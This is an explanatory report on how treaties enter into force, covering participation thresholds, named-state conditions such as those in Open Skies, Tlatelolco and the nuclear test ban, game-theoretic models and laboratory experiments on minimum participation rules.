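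Some of those figures were unverified. IMO had compiled them to calculate its members' financial contributions, and ships had moved between registers since June. According to IMO (2015), the secretary-general asked for a full check of each fleet at the time the three states deposited their instruments. For several weeks nobody knew whether the convention would enter into force on 24 November 2016, while shipowners were deciding when to buy treatment equipment. ECO Magazine's *IMO* reported that the verified share was 34.35%, so the convention had not met its threshold.

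Finland's accession on 8 September 2016 brought the members' share of world tonnage to 35.1441% (IMO, 2016), and the convention entered into force a year later. Once the date was certain, states with larger fleets joined. *Ballast Water Management Treaty Ratifications Boost* (Lakshmi, 2017) puts the share at 65.18% by June 2017. As with the Chemical Weapons Convention, many states joined after the threshold was met but before the treaty entered into force.

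### Fixed or updated shares

The Montreal and Kyoto formulas used a base year, and the Paris formula used the latest figures that countries had reported by the day of adoption. Any government could add up the shares and see how much more was needed for entry into force. But the shares go out of date. Russia's share in the Kyoto formula stayed at 17.4% no matter how far its emissions fell.

Updating the base year would not have removed Russia's veto, though. If Russia's emissions had counted at 30% below their 1990 level, with everyone else's unchanged, the countries other than Russia and the United States would have held about 49% of the total instead of 46.5%, still short of the required 55%. The old base year overstated Russia's share, but Russia had a veto because the United States refused to ratify and only industrialised countries' emissions counted.

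The shipping conventions use current figures, which keep the threshold in line with the fleet that the treaty will govern. But the amount needed can grow while governments deliberate, and it would grow much faster under a threshold based on computing power. World merchant tonnage rose by 37% between 2011 and 2020, so the recycling volume that the Hong Kong Convention required from a group of states with exactly 40% of the fleet rose from 12.5 million to 17.2 million gross tons. A state's best recycling year also drops out of the calculation after a decade, so a group of ratifying states could fall further from the threshold without any of them leaving.

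## When have treaties named the states that must join?

A named-state condition keeps a treaty from entering into force until particular states ratify it. Drafters can use one when they know from the start which states' participation is essential. They can list those states by name or identify them by description, and they often also require a number of other ratifications. Under the Kyoto Protocol's formula, by contrast, Russia's ratification became essential only after the United States had refused to ratify.

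| Treaty | Particular states required | Other ratifications required | Opened for signature | Entry into force | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 3 | None | August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 2 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 3 | 2 | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | 8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 | 40 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 | 19 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 35 |
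| Treaty on Open Skies | 11 | 9 | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 117 |

### The three Cold War governments

In the first four treaties, the required states were the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground, calls them the "Original Parties" and required only their ratification to enter into force. The three had negotiated the text among themselves, and they ratified it within ten weeks of signing. France was already testing nuclear weapons and China was about to start, but neither had to join before the treaty could take effect. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) lists 126 parties, and neither country is among them.

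The later treaties call the same three states the depositary governments. A depositary does not have to ratify a treaty unless the text requires it. Pearson and Sims list three treaties from the early 1970s, two on crimes against aircraft and one on damage caused by space objects, that had the same three depositaries but could enter into force with any five or ten ratifications. The drafters of the arms treaties therefore chose to require ratification by all three governments.

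Negotiators have also chosen not to require certain states to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states but required only three of them to ratify before it could enter into force. The other two, France and China, did not join until 1992. If the treaty had required all five, and France and China had still joined in 1992, it would have entered into force 22 years later than it did.

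Even a short list of required states can delay a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention did not enter into force until 26 March 1975, the day all three of its depositaries ratified it.

### Open Skies and the flight quotas

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military forces. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed it in March 1992. Each has a "passive quota", the number of flights it must accept a year, based roughly on the size of its territory. Under the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, the treaty would enter into force 60 days after 20 states had ratified it. Those 20 had to include the two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, and every state with a passive quota of eight or more.

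According to an American analysis of the treaty, reproduced in FAS's *Article XIII*, the negotiators wanted a guarantee that it would not enter into force without the largest states. Ten states met the quota rule: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Hungary was also required, bringing the total to eleven. Belarus qualified because it shared a quota of 42 with Russia. Its own quota might have been below the required eight.

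The condition delayed the Treaty on Open Skies by more than six years. The depositary's record, the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*, shows that eight of the eleven required states had ratified by the end of November 1994, and that Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands brought total ratifications to 22 on 28 June 1995. If any 20 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have entered into force on 27 August 1995, but it still needed Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Ukraine ratified in April 2000. Belarus had said it would act once Russia did, and the Duma approved the treaty only in April 2001, by 281 votes to 103.

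The Arms Control Association's *Russian Duma Approves Open Skies Treaty* lists cost as one reason for the Russian delay, and adds that Russia had itself raised the cost by insisting that foreign observers use Russian planes. *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* puts more weight on Russian suspicion of the treaty. In the meantime, the signatories applied parts of the treaty provisionally and flew joint trial missions, 76 of them with American participation.

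The last states to ratify could also choose the starting date. President Putin signed the Russian ratification law on 28 May 2001, but Russia and Belarus did not deposit their instruments until 2 November. The first round of flights was to run until the end of the calendar year after entry into force. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, Belarus Move Toward Open Skies Treaty Ratification* (2001) had pointed out that a start in early 2002 would give members until the end of 2003 to certify their aircraft and complete the round, a year longer than a start in 2001 would. The treaty entered into force sixty days after the deposit, on 1 January 2002, which suggests that the two governments chose the date.

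Requiring named states to join before a treaty enters into force does not keep them in it afterward. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021, as Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The treaty remains in force among the other members.

### The Tlatelolco waiver

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, had a far more demanding condition than Open Skies but took effect within fifteen months. During the negotiations, Brazil wanted it to take effect only after every Latin American state, every outside power with territory in the region and every nuclear-armed power had joined, according to the Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2017). The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had convinced Brazil that one state outside the treaty could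 endanger all the others. Mexico thought immediate unanimity was unrealistic, so it wanted the treaty to take effect country by country.

García Robles (1982), in *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone*, his Nobel lecture, describes the compromise. He had chaired the negotiations, and he recalled that entry into force had provoked probably their greatest discussion. The article they adopted starts with Brazil's position. In the text reproduced by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty enters into force among the states that have ratified it once four requirements are met:

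1. All the Latin American and Caribbean states eligible when the treaty opened for signature have ratified it.
2. All outside states responsible for territory in the zone have ratified Protocol I, which extends the ban to that territory.
3. All powers possessing nuclear weapons have ratified Protocol II, in which they promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.
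4. The members have agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The second paragraph lets any signatory waive some or all of the four requirements by attaching a declaration to its ratification, either when it deposits the ratification or later. The treaty then enters into force for that state once the remaining requirements are met, or at once if it has waived all four. A government could, for example, agree to be bound before all its neighbours have joined but still insist on promises from the nuclear powers.

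Once the treaty had entered into force in this way for eleven states, a majority of the 21 in the negotiations, Mexico, the depositary, had to call a meeting to set up the treaty's agency. Under the text, only the agency depended on reaching eleven, although the Wilson Center's history says the treaty itself did. Reference works give different dates because there were two steps. CSIS's *Latin America Has Offered a Response to Nuclear Uncertainty since 55 Years* (2022) uses 22 April 1968, when El Salvador joined Mexico and the treaty first had two members. NTI uses 25 April 1969, when it had eleven. The agency's General Conference opened that September.

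Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the requirements, so the treaty did not bind it until it declared a waiver in 1994. A state can also cancel its waiver. The cancellation takes effect on the day the state delivers its notice, whereas withdrawal from the treaty takes three months.

By August 1982 the treaty had 22 parties. Cuba was the last country in the region to ratify, on 23 October 2002. Under Brazil's preferred rule, the treaty would have bound nobody until then, 34 years after it first bound Mexico and El Salvador. But the waiver did not bring in the countries that worried outsiders most, Argentina and Brazil. They had the region's most advanced nuclear industries, and Brazil started a secret military nuclear programme in the mid-1970s. Both became full members only in the mid-1990s. García Robles claimed only that no state could force another to join the zone or prevent others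 from creating it, and the record supports him on both points.

### Conditions that governments add for themselves

At Tlatelolco, states could remove conditions that the treaty contained, whereas in the 1920s and 1930s governments added conditions to a convention on the arms trade. The convention, signed in Geneva on 17 June 1925, would have created a system for supervising exports. It required any 14 ratifications and would take effect four months after France, the depositary, had notified the signatories. Although it received 16 ratifications, it never entered into force.

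Britain ratified on condition that nine other countries also ratified: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. A minister gave Parliament the list in 1930, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. Hansard (1931) shows that by February 1931, Denmark, France, Sweden and Australia had also made their consent depend on other powers.

The US Senate added its own list in June 1934. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)* quotes the reservation, under which the convention would not bind the United States until it was in force for Belgium, the British Empire, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States were now waiting for each other. An agreement between them to act together would not have been enough, because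 Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy and Japan were on both lists and never ratified.

The depositary then had to decide whether conditional ratifications counted towards the threshold of 14. Marrin, an American diplomat in Paris, reported in 1935 that the French foreign ministry would not count the American ratification until its condition had been fulfilled. *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State* records that Washington asked why France had nevertheless accepted for deposit conditional ratifications from Britain, Australia, Denmark, Sweden and France itself. Without those five and the American one, at most ten of the 16 ratifications could count, four short of the threshold.

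The same conference produced the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war. Delegates signed it on the same day, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. The protocol binds each state only towards other parties, and some governments also expressly reserved the right to use the weapons against non-parties. An early member therefore gave up nothing in a war with an outsider. The arms trade convention could not easily protect early members in the same way, because an exporter that accepted supervision could lose orders to one that did not.

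START II shows the same problem between two states. In January 1993, the United States and Russia signed this treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, and the US Senate approved it in January 1996. In 1997 they agreed on a protocol moving the deadline for the cuts from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. They also signed agreements clarifying the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The protocol was meant to make START II easier for the Duma to accept, but the Duma postponed votes after American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999, according to the Arms Control Association.

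The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000. As the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* explains, the ratification law barred the treaty from entering into force until the United States had approved both the protocol and the 1997 missile defence agreements. The United States never approved both, so although both legislatures had voted for START II, they had not approved the same package. On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared START II void.

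The president could satisfy most of the conditions that the US Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Duma's condition required the US Senate to act on the missile defence agreements, which had doubtful support there, and neither government could secure that action by itself.

### Why some conditions worked

Each state that must join has a veto over entry into force, whether the treaty names the states or describes them, but a description also gives a reason for including each one. Pearson and Sims rejected a list for their proposed biological weapons protocol partly because they saw no fair way to draw one up. The drafters of the 1996 test ban could choose their 44 states from published tables of nuclear reactors, but the ability to grow microorganisms was too widespread for a comparable table. Open Skies used a figure that its signatories had already negotiated for another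 purpose, and fixed it in an annex so that nobody could dispute which states were covered.

Unless a treaty fixes its description of the states that must join, the description can come to cover new ones. Tlatelolco's third requirement was that "all powers possessing nuclear weapons" join Protocol II. In 1967 that meant five countries, all of which had joined by 1982. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and have not joined, so the requirement, read literally, is still unmet. This has no practical effect now that the treaty is in force for all 33 countries of the region.

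The more states a treaty names, the greater the risk that it never enters into force. Suppose that each required state has a 90% chance of ratifying within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 73% with three states, 31% with eleven and about 1% with 44. Real governments influence one another, as Belarus and Russia did, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the odds fall. Treaties with short lists can fail too. START II needed only two states but never entered into force. A 1922 treaty on submarines and poison gas, negotiated by five powers in Washington, failed because France objected to the submarine rules, according to *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*.

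The number of states named mattered less than whether they still wanted the treaty when the time came to ratify. The governments that had to ratify the Partial Test Ban Treaty had written it, and they ratified it within weeks. France had also helped to negotiate the Washington treaty, and Russia had signed both START II and Open Skies, but this early support did not guarantee that they would still want to ratify later. In the seven years after Russia signed START II, the Duma's view of it changed with the bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia, which had nothing to do with the treaty's terms.

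Of these treaties, only Tlatelolco had a clause that let willing states bring it into force among themselves without the holdouts. Mexico and its neighbours could benefit without Brazil because the nuclear powers' promises in Protocol II protected every member of the zone, however few there were. A similar clause would probably have done less for Open Skies. With one, the 22 states that had ratified by 1995 could have started flying over one another, but most were NATO members or hoped to be, and they most wanted to observe Russia.

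## What does game theory say about participation thresholds?

Economists have studied participation thresholds mainly with environmental treaties in mind. Their models assume that each state would like the others to restrain themselves while it carries on as before, a problem that also arises in arms control.

### A treaty among ten states

Suppose that each of N states can restrain itself, for instance by giving up a polluting chemical. A state that does so loses c, and every state, including that one, gains b. The problem arises when b < c < Nb. Each state then loses more than it gains from its own restraint, but if all N states restrain themselves, each has a net gain of Nb − c.

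Without a treaty, no state restrains itself. A state that restrains itself gains b but loses c, so it is worse off by c − b whatever the others do. A treaty that binds each state as soon as it ratifies does not help, because ratifying then leaves a state worse off by the same amount.

Now suppose the treaty binds its members only once m states have ratified. If exactly m ratify, each member gets mb − c and each outsider gets mb. If one of the members had refused, every state would have got zero, so ratifying is worthwhile as long as mb ≥ c. An outsider has no reason to join as well, because the treaty is already in force and joining would lower its payoff by c − b. The treaty therefore has exactly m members, each of which knows that the treaty depends on its ratification.

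With N = 10, b = 1 and c = 3, the payoffs are:

| Threshold m | Each member | Each outsider | All ten states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| 10 | 7 | No outsiders | 70 |

At a threshold of three, members only break even, so no lower threshold could work. At a threshold of six, outsiders get twice as much as members, but a member that refused to join would get zero instead of 3.

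The treaty can also fail at any of these thresholds. If no state expects the others to ratify, none has a reason to go first, because its own ratification would make no difference. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, note that this outcome is always possible in theory but argue that it is unstable, because a state loses nothing by ratifying a treaty that has not entered into force. In practice, ratification takes parliamentary time and political favours, so waiting may appeal to governments more than it does in the model. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents participation rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

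### Who chooses the number?

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries that could free-ride would agree to a threshold at all. In their model, countries choose the threshold before they decide whether to join. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, work out a simple case in which all the players are alike. Nobody knows in advance who will end up inside the agreement, so each player has an m/N chance of being a member and expects to get

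mb − (m/N)c

In the ten-state example this is 0.7 times the threshold m, which gives 2.1 for a threshold of three, 4.2 for six and 7 for ten. Every state therefore prefers a threshold of ten, even though each would most like to stay outside the treaty.

That agreement can break down if one state is sure it can stay outside. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may obtain a rule that allows a free rider. In the example, a state that insists on a threshold of nine and then stays out gets 9 instead of 7. The other nine get 6 each instead of 7, but this is still much better than no treaty, so they may accept that threshold.

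Weaker countries have reason to resist such a rule. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) draws on a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations and reports that small countries with little bargaining power tend to prefer large minimum memberships.

### Refusals and the temptation to go ahead

The calculation so far assumes that every state gains equally from the treaty. Suppose instead that the tenth state gains only 0.25 from each state's restraint, while the other nine still gain 1. With a threshold of ten, it would gain 2.5 and give up 3, so it refuses to join. The others could persuade it to join with a payment of just over 0.5. But they stand to lose 63 between them if the treaty fails, so the tenth state can ask for far more than it needs, as Russia could over Kyoto.

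If the treaty could start with nine members, those nine would get 6 each without the tenth state and 7 each with it, so they would pay at most 9 in total for its ratification. The tenth state would get 2.25 by staying out, so it would want at least 2.75 to join. Removing its veto therefore reduces the most it can demand from 63 to 9, but raises the least it will accept from 0.5 to 2.75.

Some states would rather have no treaty, for example because they want to keep testing a weapon or think they are winning an arms race. The risk that the treaty will fail gives them no reason to ratify. If their ratification is required, they can keep the treaty from entering into force by withholding it. Other states could change their minds by offering them something or penalising them, but not by raising the threshold.

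Even among identical states, a high threshold works only if governments believe nobody will lower it. Suppose nine states have ratified a treaty that needs ten, and the tenth refuses. The nine can give up and get zero, or sign a new treaty among themselves and get 6 each, so they do better by going ahead. If the tenth state foresees this, it expects 9 from refusing and only 7 from ratifying.

The same reasoning applies to the new treaty. If eight states would go ahead without a ninth, the ninth has a reason to refuse too. The process stops at four members, because if one of the four refused, the other three would only break even by continuing. The economist Scott Barrett and others found a similar result in the 1990s for agreements without a threshold. In Gerber and colleagues' summary of that literature, stable coalitions usually have only a few members.

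### What people did in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these predictions by giving people money that they can keep or pay into a common fund. The fund pays everyone in the group, including those who contributed nothing. Players can join an agreement that forces its members to contribute, and the experimenters vary how many must join before it takes effect. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, also varied the number of players. The table shows their results and those of the two earlier experiments.

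| Experiment | Group size | Rule | Rounds with an agreement | Average contribution, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | 4 | All four must join | 57% | 68% |
| | 4 | Three must join | 44% | 46.5% |
| | 4 | Four must join; if that fails, three | 53% | 62% |
| McEvoy and colleagues | 6 | Group votes on the number; all contributions count | 85% | 80% |
| | 6 | Group votes on the number; only the first three contributions count | 47.5% | 32.5% |
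| Detemple and Kosfeld | 4 | Everyone willing to join must approve | 39% | 60% |
| | 8 | The same | 15% | 32% |
| | 12 | The same | 11% | 24% |

The first of these experiments involved 196 students in Hamburg, who played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each student started a round with 20 points, and every point contributed to the fund gave 0.4 points to each of the four. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 points. If three contributed everything and the fourth kept everything, the three ended with 24 points each and the fourth with 44.

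Lowering the requirement from four members to three reduced the share of rounds with an agreement, though not by a statistically significant amount. Agreements were also smaller, and average contributions fell from 13.6 points to 9.3. Students who stayed out under the three-member rule earned about 27 points a round on average, slightly less than the 28 that the average student earned when all four had to join. They could do very well when the other three formed an agreement, but often no agreement formed.

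In another version, the group got a second chance with a threshold of three if it failed to get all four members. Groups formed 62% of their agreements at the first attempt, although on one strict reading of the theory that attempt should always fail, because everyone knows that an easier one will follow. The second chance weakened the threat, since all four joined in only 35% of rounds, compared with 57% when there was no fallback. Average contributions were 12.4 points, compared with 13.6 without the fallback, but the difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, the temptation to lower the threshold did less damage than the theory predicts.

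McEvoy and colleagues let groups choose their own threshold. Their 72 participants played in fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. They voted openly on the number of members required, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. They then decided whether to join while watching a live count of the others' decisions, so they could see when the agreement depended on them.

When every contribution benefited the group, groups usually chose a threshold of six, and all six joined in 82 of those 86 rounds. In other sessions, contributions after the first three were worthless, so the group would have earned the most with three members and three free riders. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement formed in only 28 of those 59. In 18 of the failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold.

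These people would have profited from joining. In the basic version of the game, a member of a three-person agreement gained 3.5 points and an outsider gained 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of inequality. In their view, some people were happy for three others to form an agreement but preferred having no agreement to joining one while others benefited without joining. Players may also have refused in one round to push the others into joining in the next, since the groups stayed together for 20 rounds.

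Gerber and colleagues interpret their own data differently, concluding that most of their students tolerated a free rider and that at most a third were strongly averse to inequality. The two findings are compatible, because a minority can block an agreement that needs every member.

The third experiment measured that damage. Detemple and Kosfeld had 308 students play 20 rounds in groups of four, eight or twelve, with no fixed threshold. Players first said whether they were willing to commit themselves. The willing ones then voted on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against stopped them.

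About a fifth of the players always voted no when at least three-quarters of the group, but not everyone, had volunteered, and nearly always voted yes when everyone had. The share of such players did not differ significantly between small and large groups, but the chance that a group had at least one rose from 42% with four players to 77% with eight and 90% with twelve. If one person in five behaves this way, random assignment to groups would give 59%, 83% and 93%. The observed figures are lower partly because the researchers could identify these players only if they had volunteered and faced such a vote.

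Blocking an almost complete agreement might still be worthwhile if it led the remaining players to join. After a blocked vote, a player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four and 28% of the time in the larger groups. Blocking therefore failed more often than it succeeded, even though everyone would have earned more from a complete agreement than from none.

### The price of a long list

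Requiring a long list of states to ratify is risky even if each one is nearly certain to do so. If each of n states ratifies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them ratify is pⁿ. For the 44 states that must ratify the nuclear test ban, that is 41% when p is 98% and about 10% when p is 95%. Each state would have to be about 98.4% likely to ratify for the treaty to have even odds of entering into force.

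Allowing a few states to stay out makes entry into force much more likely. If each of the 44 states independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that at least 43 ratify is 35%, and the chance that at least 40 ratify is 93%.

The odds also improve if governments act together. If the 44 states formed eleven blocs of four, and each bloc decided as one with a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 57% instead of 10%. But states can also wait for one another, as Britain and the United States did over the 1925 arms trade convention, and then the odds may be worse than if each state decided independently.

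The risk of an accidental failure also changes the best threshold in the ten-state example. Suppose that each state has an independent 5% chance of being unable to ratify, perhaps because its parliament is deadlocked, and that exactly the required number join whenever enough states are able to. With a threshold of ten, the treaty enters into force 60% of the time and each state's expected payoff is 4.2. With a threshold of nine, it enters into force 91% of the time and the average expected payoff rises to 5.8, even though one state free-rides. With a threshold of eight, the average is 5.5. Requiring all ten is best only if each state is at least 98.9% likely to be able to ratify.

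### When a holdout can gain an advantage

A treaty can work without a country only if restraint by the others still has some benefit. Suppose ten countries are the only suppliers of a dangerous material, and a buyer needs only one of them. If all ten stop selling, each gains 10. If even one continues, the others gain nothing and still lose 3 each by stopping. A threshold of nine would be useless here, since the treaty could take effect with nine members that each lose 3 for no benefit.

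A threshold of ten works better in this case than in the environmental model. No supplier can free-ride, because refusing leaves it with zero instead of 7. If one supplier refuses, the other nine have no reason to go ahead without it, so their threat to abandon the treaty is believable. The threshold also removes each supplier's remaining worry that it might stop selling while another carries on. Diallo makes a similar point about treaties whose obligations are so interwoven that each party must perform them towards all the others. In those treaties, the key states must agree to take part before anyone is bound.

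Many arms treaties fall between the two cases. Members of a pollution treaty are at least as well off as they would be without it, even when a country stays out, but members of an arms treaty can end up worse off if an outsider keeps its weapons.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let each outsider gain an advantage a over each member, and let the member lose the same amount. If exactly m states ratify, each member now gets

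mb − c − a(N − m)

With a = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, a member gets −7 at a threshold of three and −1 at a threshold of six. Members gain only if the threshold is at least seven, compared with four in the original model. The temptation to stay out is also greater. If the other nine states restrain themselves, the tenth gets 18 by staying out and only 7 by joining. In the original model, it gets 9 by staying out.

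But a very large advantage can make refusing less attractive. With a = 1, nine members would still gain 5 each by going ahead without the tenth state, so the tenth state can hope that they will. With a = 7, they would lose 1 each, so the tenth state must expect no treaty unless it joins. A condition naming a dangerous rival can therefore be easier to believe than one naming a minor polluter, though it still will not persuade a rival that prefers an arms race to the treaty.

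The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of rivalry. In all three, outsiders could free-ride but could not harm the members. The software also collected members' contributions automatically, so nobody could join and then cheat, as a party to an arms treaty might secretly do. The finding that strict rules can work well in small groups is therefore most relevant to treaties with few members and reliable inspection.

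The advantage also differs between pairs of states, although the formula assumes it is the same for all of them. A government deciding whether to give up a weapon may care a great deal about one neighbour and hardly at all about a distant country that has never had it.

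## Why has the nuclear test ban treaty not entered into force?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids its parties to set off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for a civil purpose such as excavation. It can enter into force only when all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and nine of them have not. On 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty. That completed the treaty's membership in the Pacific, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), a release from the treaty's provisional organisation in Vienna. It did not bring entry into force any closer, because Tonga, like 143 of the other states that have ratified, is not an Annex 2 state.

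### How the 44 states got on the list

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of the 44 required states deposits its ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature on 24 September 1996. According to FAS's *Article XIV*, an American government analysis of the clause, all 44 had to ratify by 28 March 1998 for the treaty to enter into force on the earliest possible date. Only Japan, Peru, Slovakia and Austria had done so by then.

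To be on the list of states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, a state had to belong to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996 and to have taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in one of two International Atomic Energy Agency tables, which list power reactors and research reactors. Annex 2 names the states that met these criteria, so a state cannot get off the list by closing its reactors. In *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, a law review article about the clause, Koplow (2017) explains that diplomats borrow lists made for other purposes because picking out countries directly is unusual.

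The reactor tables included the eight states that mattered most: the five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and the three states with nuclear capability that had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). The other 36 had already promised, in that treaty or a regional one, not to acquire nuclear weapons. Including them made the list seem less directed at the eight, but it also allowed any of the 36 to block entry into force. Three of them, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are among the listed states that have not ratified the test ban treaty.

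### Who insisted, and why

Negotiations began in January 1994, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. Koplow identifies China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt as the core group that demanded a strict condition for entry into force. Proposed lists of required ratifiers ranged from 29 to 93 countries. Negotiators also saw that the Chemical Weapons Convention might soon enter into force without the United States or Russia, and they wanted to avoid the same outcome for the test ban.

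The five governments had different reasons. *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to be sure that China would join, and may have thought it would not do so without India. Egypt was pressing Israel to give up its nuclear option. Pakistan's position followed from its rivalry with India.

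British insistence baffled other delegations, since none of the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty obviously threatened Britain. The British ambassador said at one point that the aim was to persuade Pakistan to sign by assuring it that the treaty would not take effect until India had joined too, but Pakistan still has not signed.

It is uncertain how firmly these governments would have insisted on the condition. China's ambassador never called it a deal-breaker. A former State Department official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the conference missed its September 1996 deadline, the five nuclear-weapon states should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If that recollection is right, Russia could have accepted a treaty that could enter into force without India, Israel and Pakistan. Few negotiators in Geneva knew about the memo. The chairman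 of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, believed China and Russia would reject any draft without a strict condition, and he feared having to start again.

The United States suggested that ratification by 95% of the countries on a list should be enough for the treaty to enter into force, but it eventually accepted a requirement that all of them ratify. According to Koplow, it hoped that political pressure would persuade the remaining countries to ratify, and most negotiators expected a delay of no more than a few years.

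### The alternatives on the table

Several delegations saw the danger of a veto and proposed ways to avoid it.

| Proposal | Tabled by | How it would have worked | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual waiver | Australia | Each ratifying state could waive the list for itself, as at Tlatelolco | A few early members could not run worldwide monitoring and inspections |
| List with a way round a veto | Iran | The treaty could start without every listed state | It might start without three of the eight states that mattered most |
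| Provisional application | Austria | If the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, ratifying states could meet and agree to apply it provisionally | It would lack full legal force, so a suspect state could refuse an inspection |
| Disarmament pledge | India | The treaty would start only after all parties had committed themselves to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years | Other delegations doubted that India meant it seriously |

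Most members of the conference expected a list combined with some kind of waiver. The objection to Australia's version had some merit in 1996, because the Latin American zone could rely on existing international inspectors while the test ban needed a new global monitoring network. The objection looks weaker now, since the signatories have built most of that network even though the treaty is not in force.

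### India's objection

In March 1996 the British delegation proposed an entry-into-force condition openly aimed at the eight states. It would have covered countries on the reactor list that no treaty barred from acquiring nuclear weapons. The proposal had little support. India and Israel objected to being singled out, while Japan and South Africa feared that grouping India, Israel and Pakistan with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would make the three countries' weapons seem legitimate.

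Ramaker's first draft, on 28 May, required ratification by the 37 states due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory in the monitoring network. The argument was that offering to host a facility already implied a commitment to the treaty. India, which the condition was meant to tie to the treaty, called the tactics of some nuclear-weapon states coercive and withdrew its stations from the network on 26 June. The final text replaced the monitoring list with the reactor tables, which still included India.

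India also objected to the treaty itself, arguing that a ban on testing would freeze weapons programmes at different levels and leave the five nuclear-weapon states permanently ahead unless they also agreed to a timetable for disarmament. Many non-aligned countries shared part of this complaint. But the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* recounts that India refused to work with them on joint language for the preamble and said it would negotiate only with the five. The Western nuclear powers replied that they would not strengthen the preamble unless India promised to sign.

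India may also have wanted to keep the option of testing. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who became prime minister in May 1996, reportedly authorised nuclear tests at once, but his government fell before they could take place. India tested two years later. Leaving India off the list might therefore not have persuaded it to sign, but it would have prevented India from blocking the treaty for others.

### The Senate vote and Russia's withdrawal

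The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and the United States was the first country to sign it. By early October 1999, 26 of the 44 Annex 2 states had ratified it. On 13 October the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority required. Republican opponents argued that it would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

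When the US Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, that treaty was days from entering into force with or without the United States. The test ban treaty, by contrast, could not enter into force without US ratification. Senators who opposed it could therefore block it for every country by voting no, without worrying that the United States would be left out.

Ten more Annex 2 states ratified after the Senate vote, including Russia on 30 June 2000. Indonesia was the last, on 6 February 2012, bringing the total to 36. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue American ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never had enough votes in the Senate. The first Trump administration declined to ask the Senate to reconsider, and President Biden supported the treaty without pressing for a vote.

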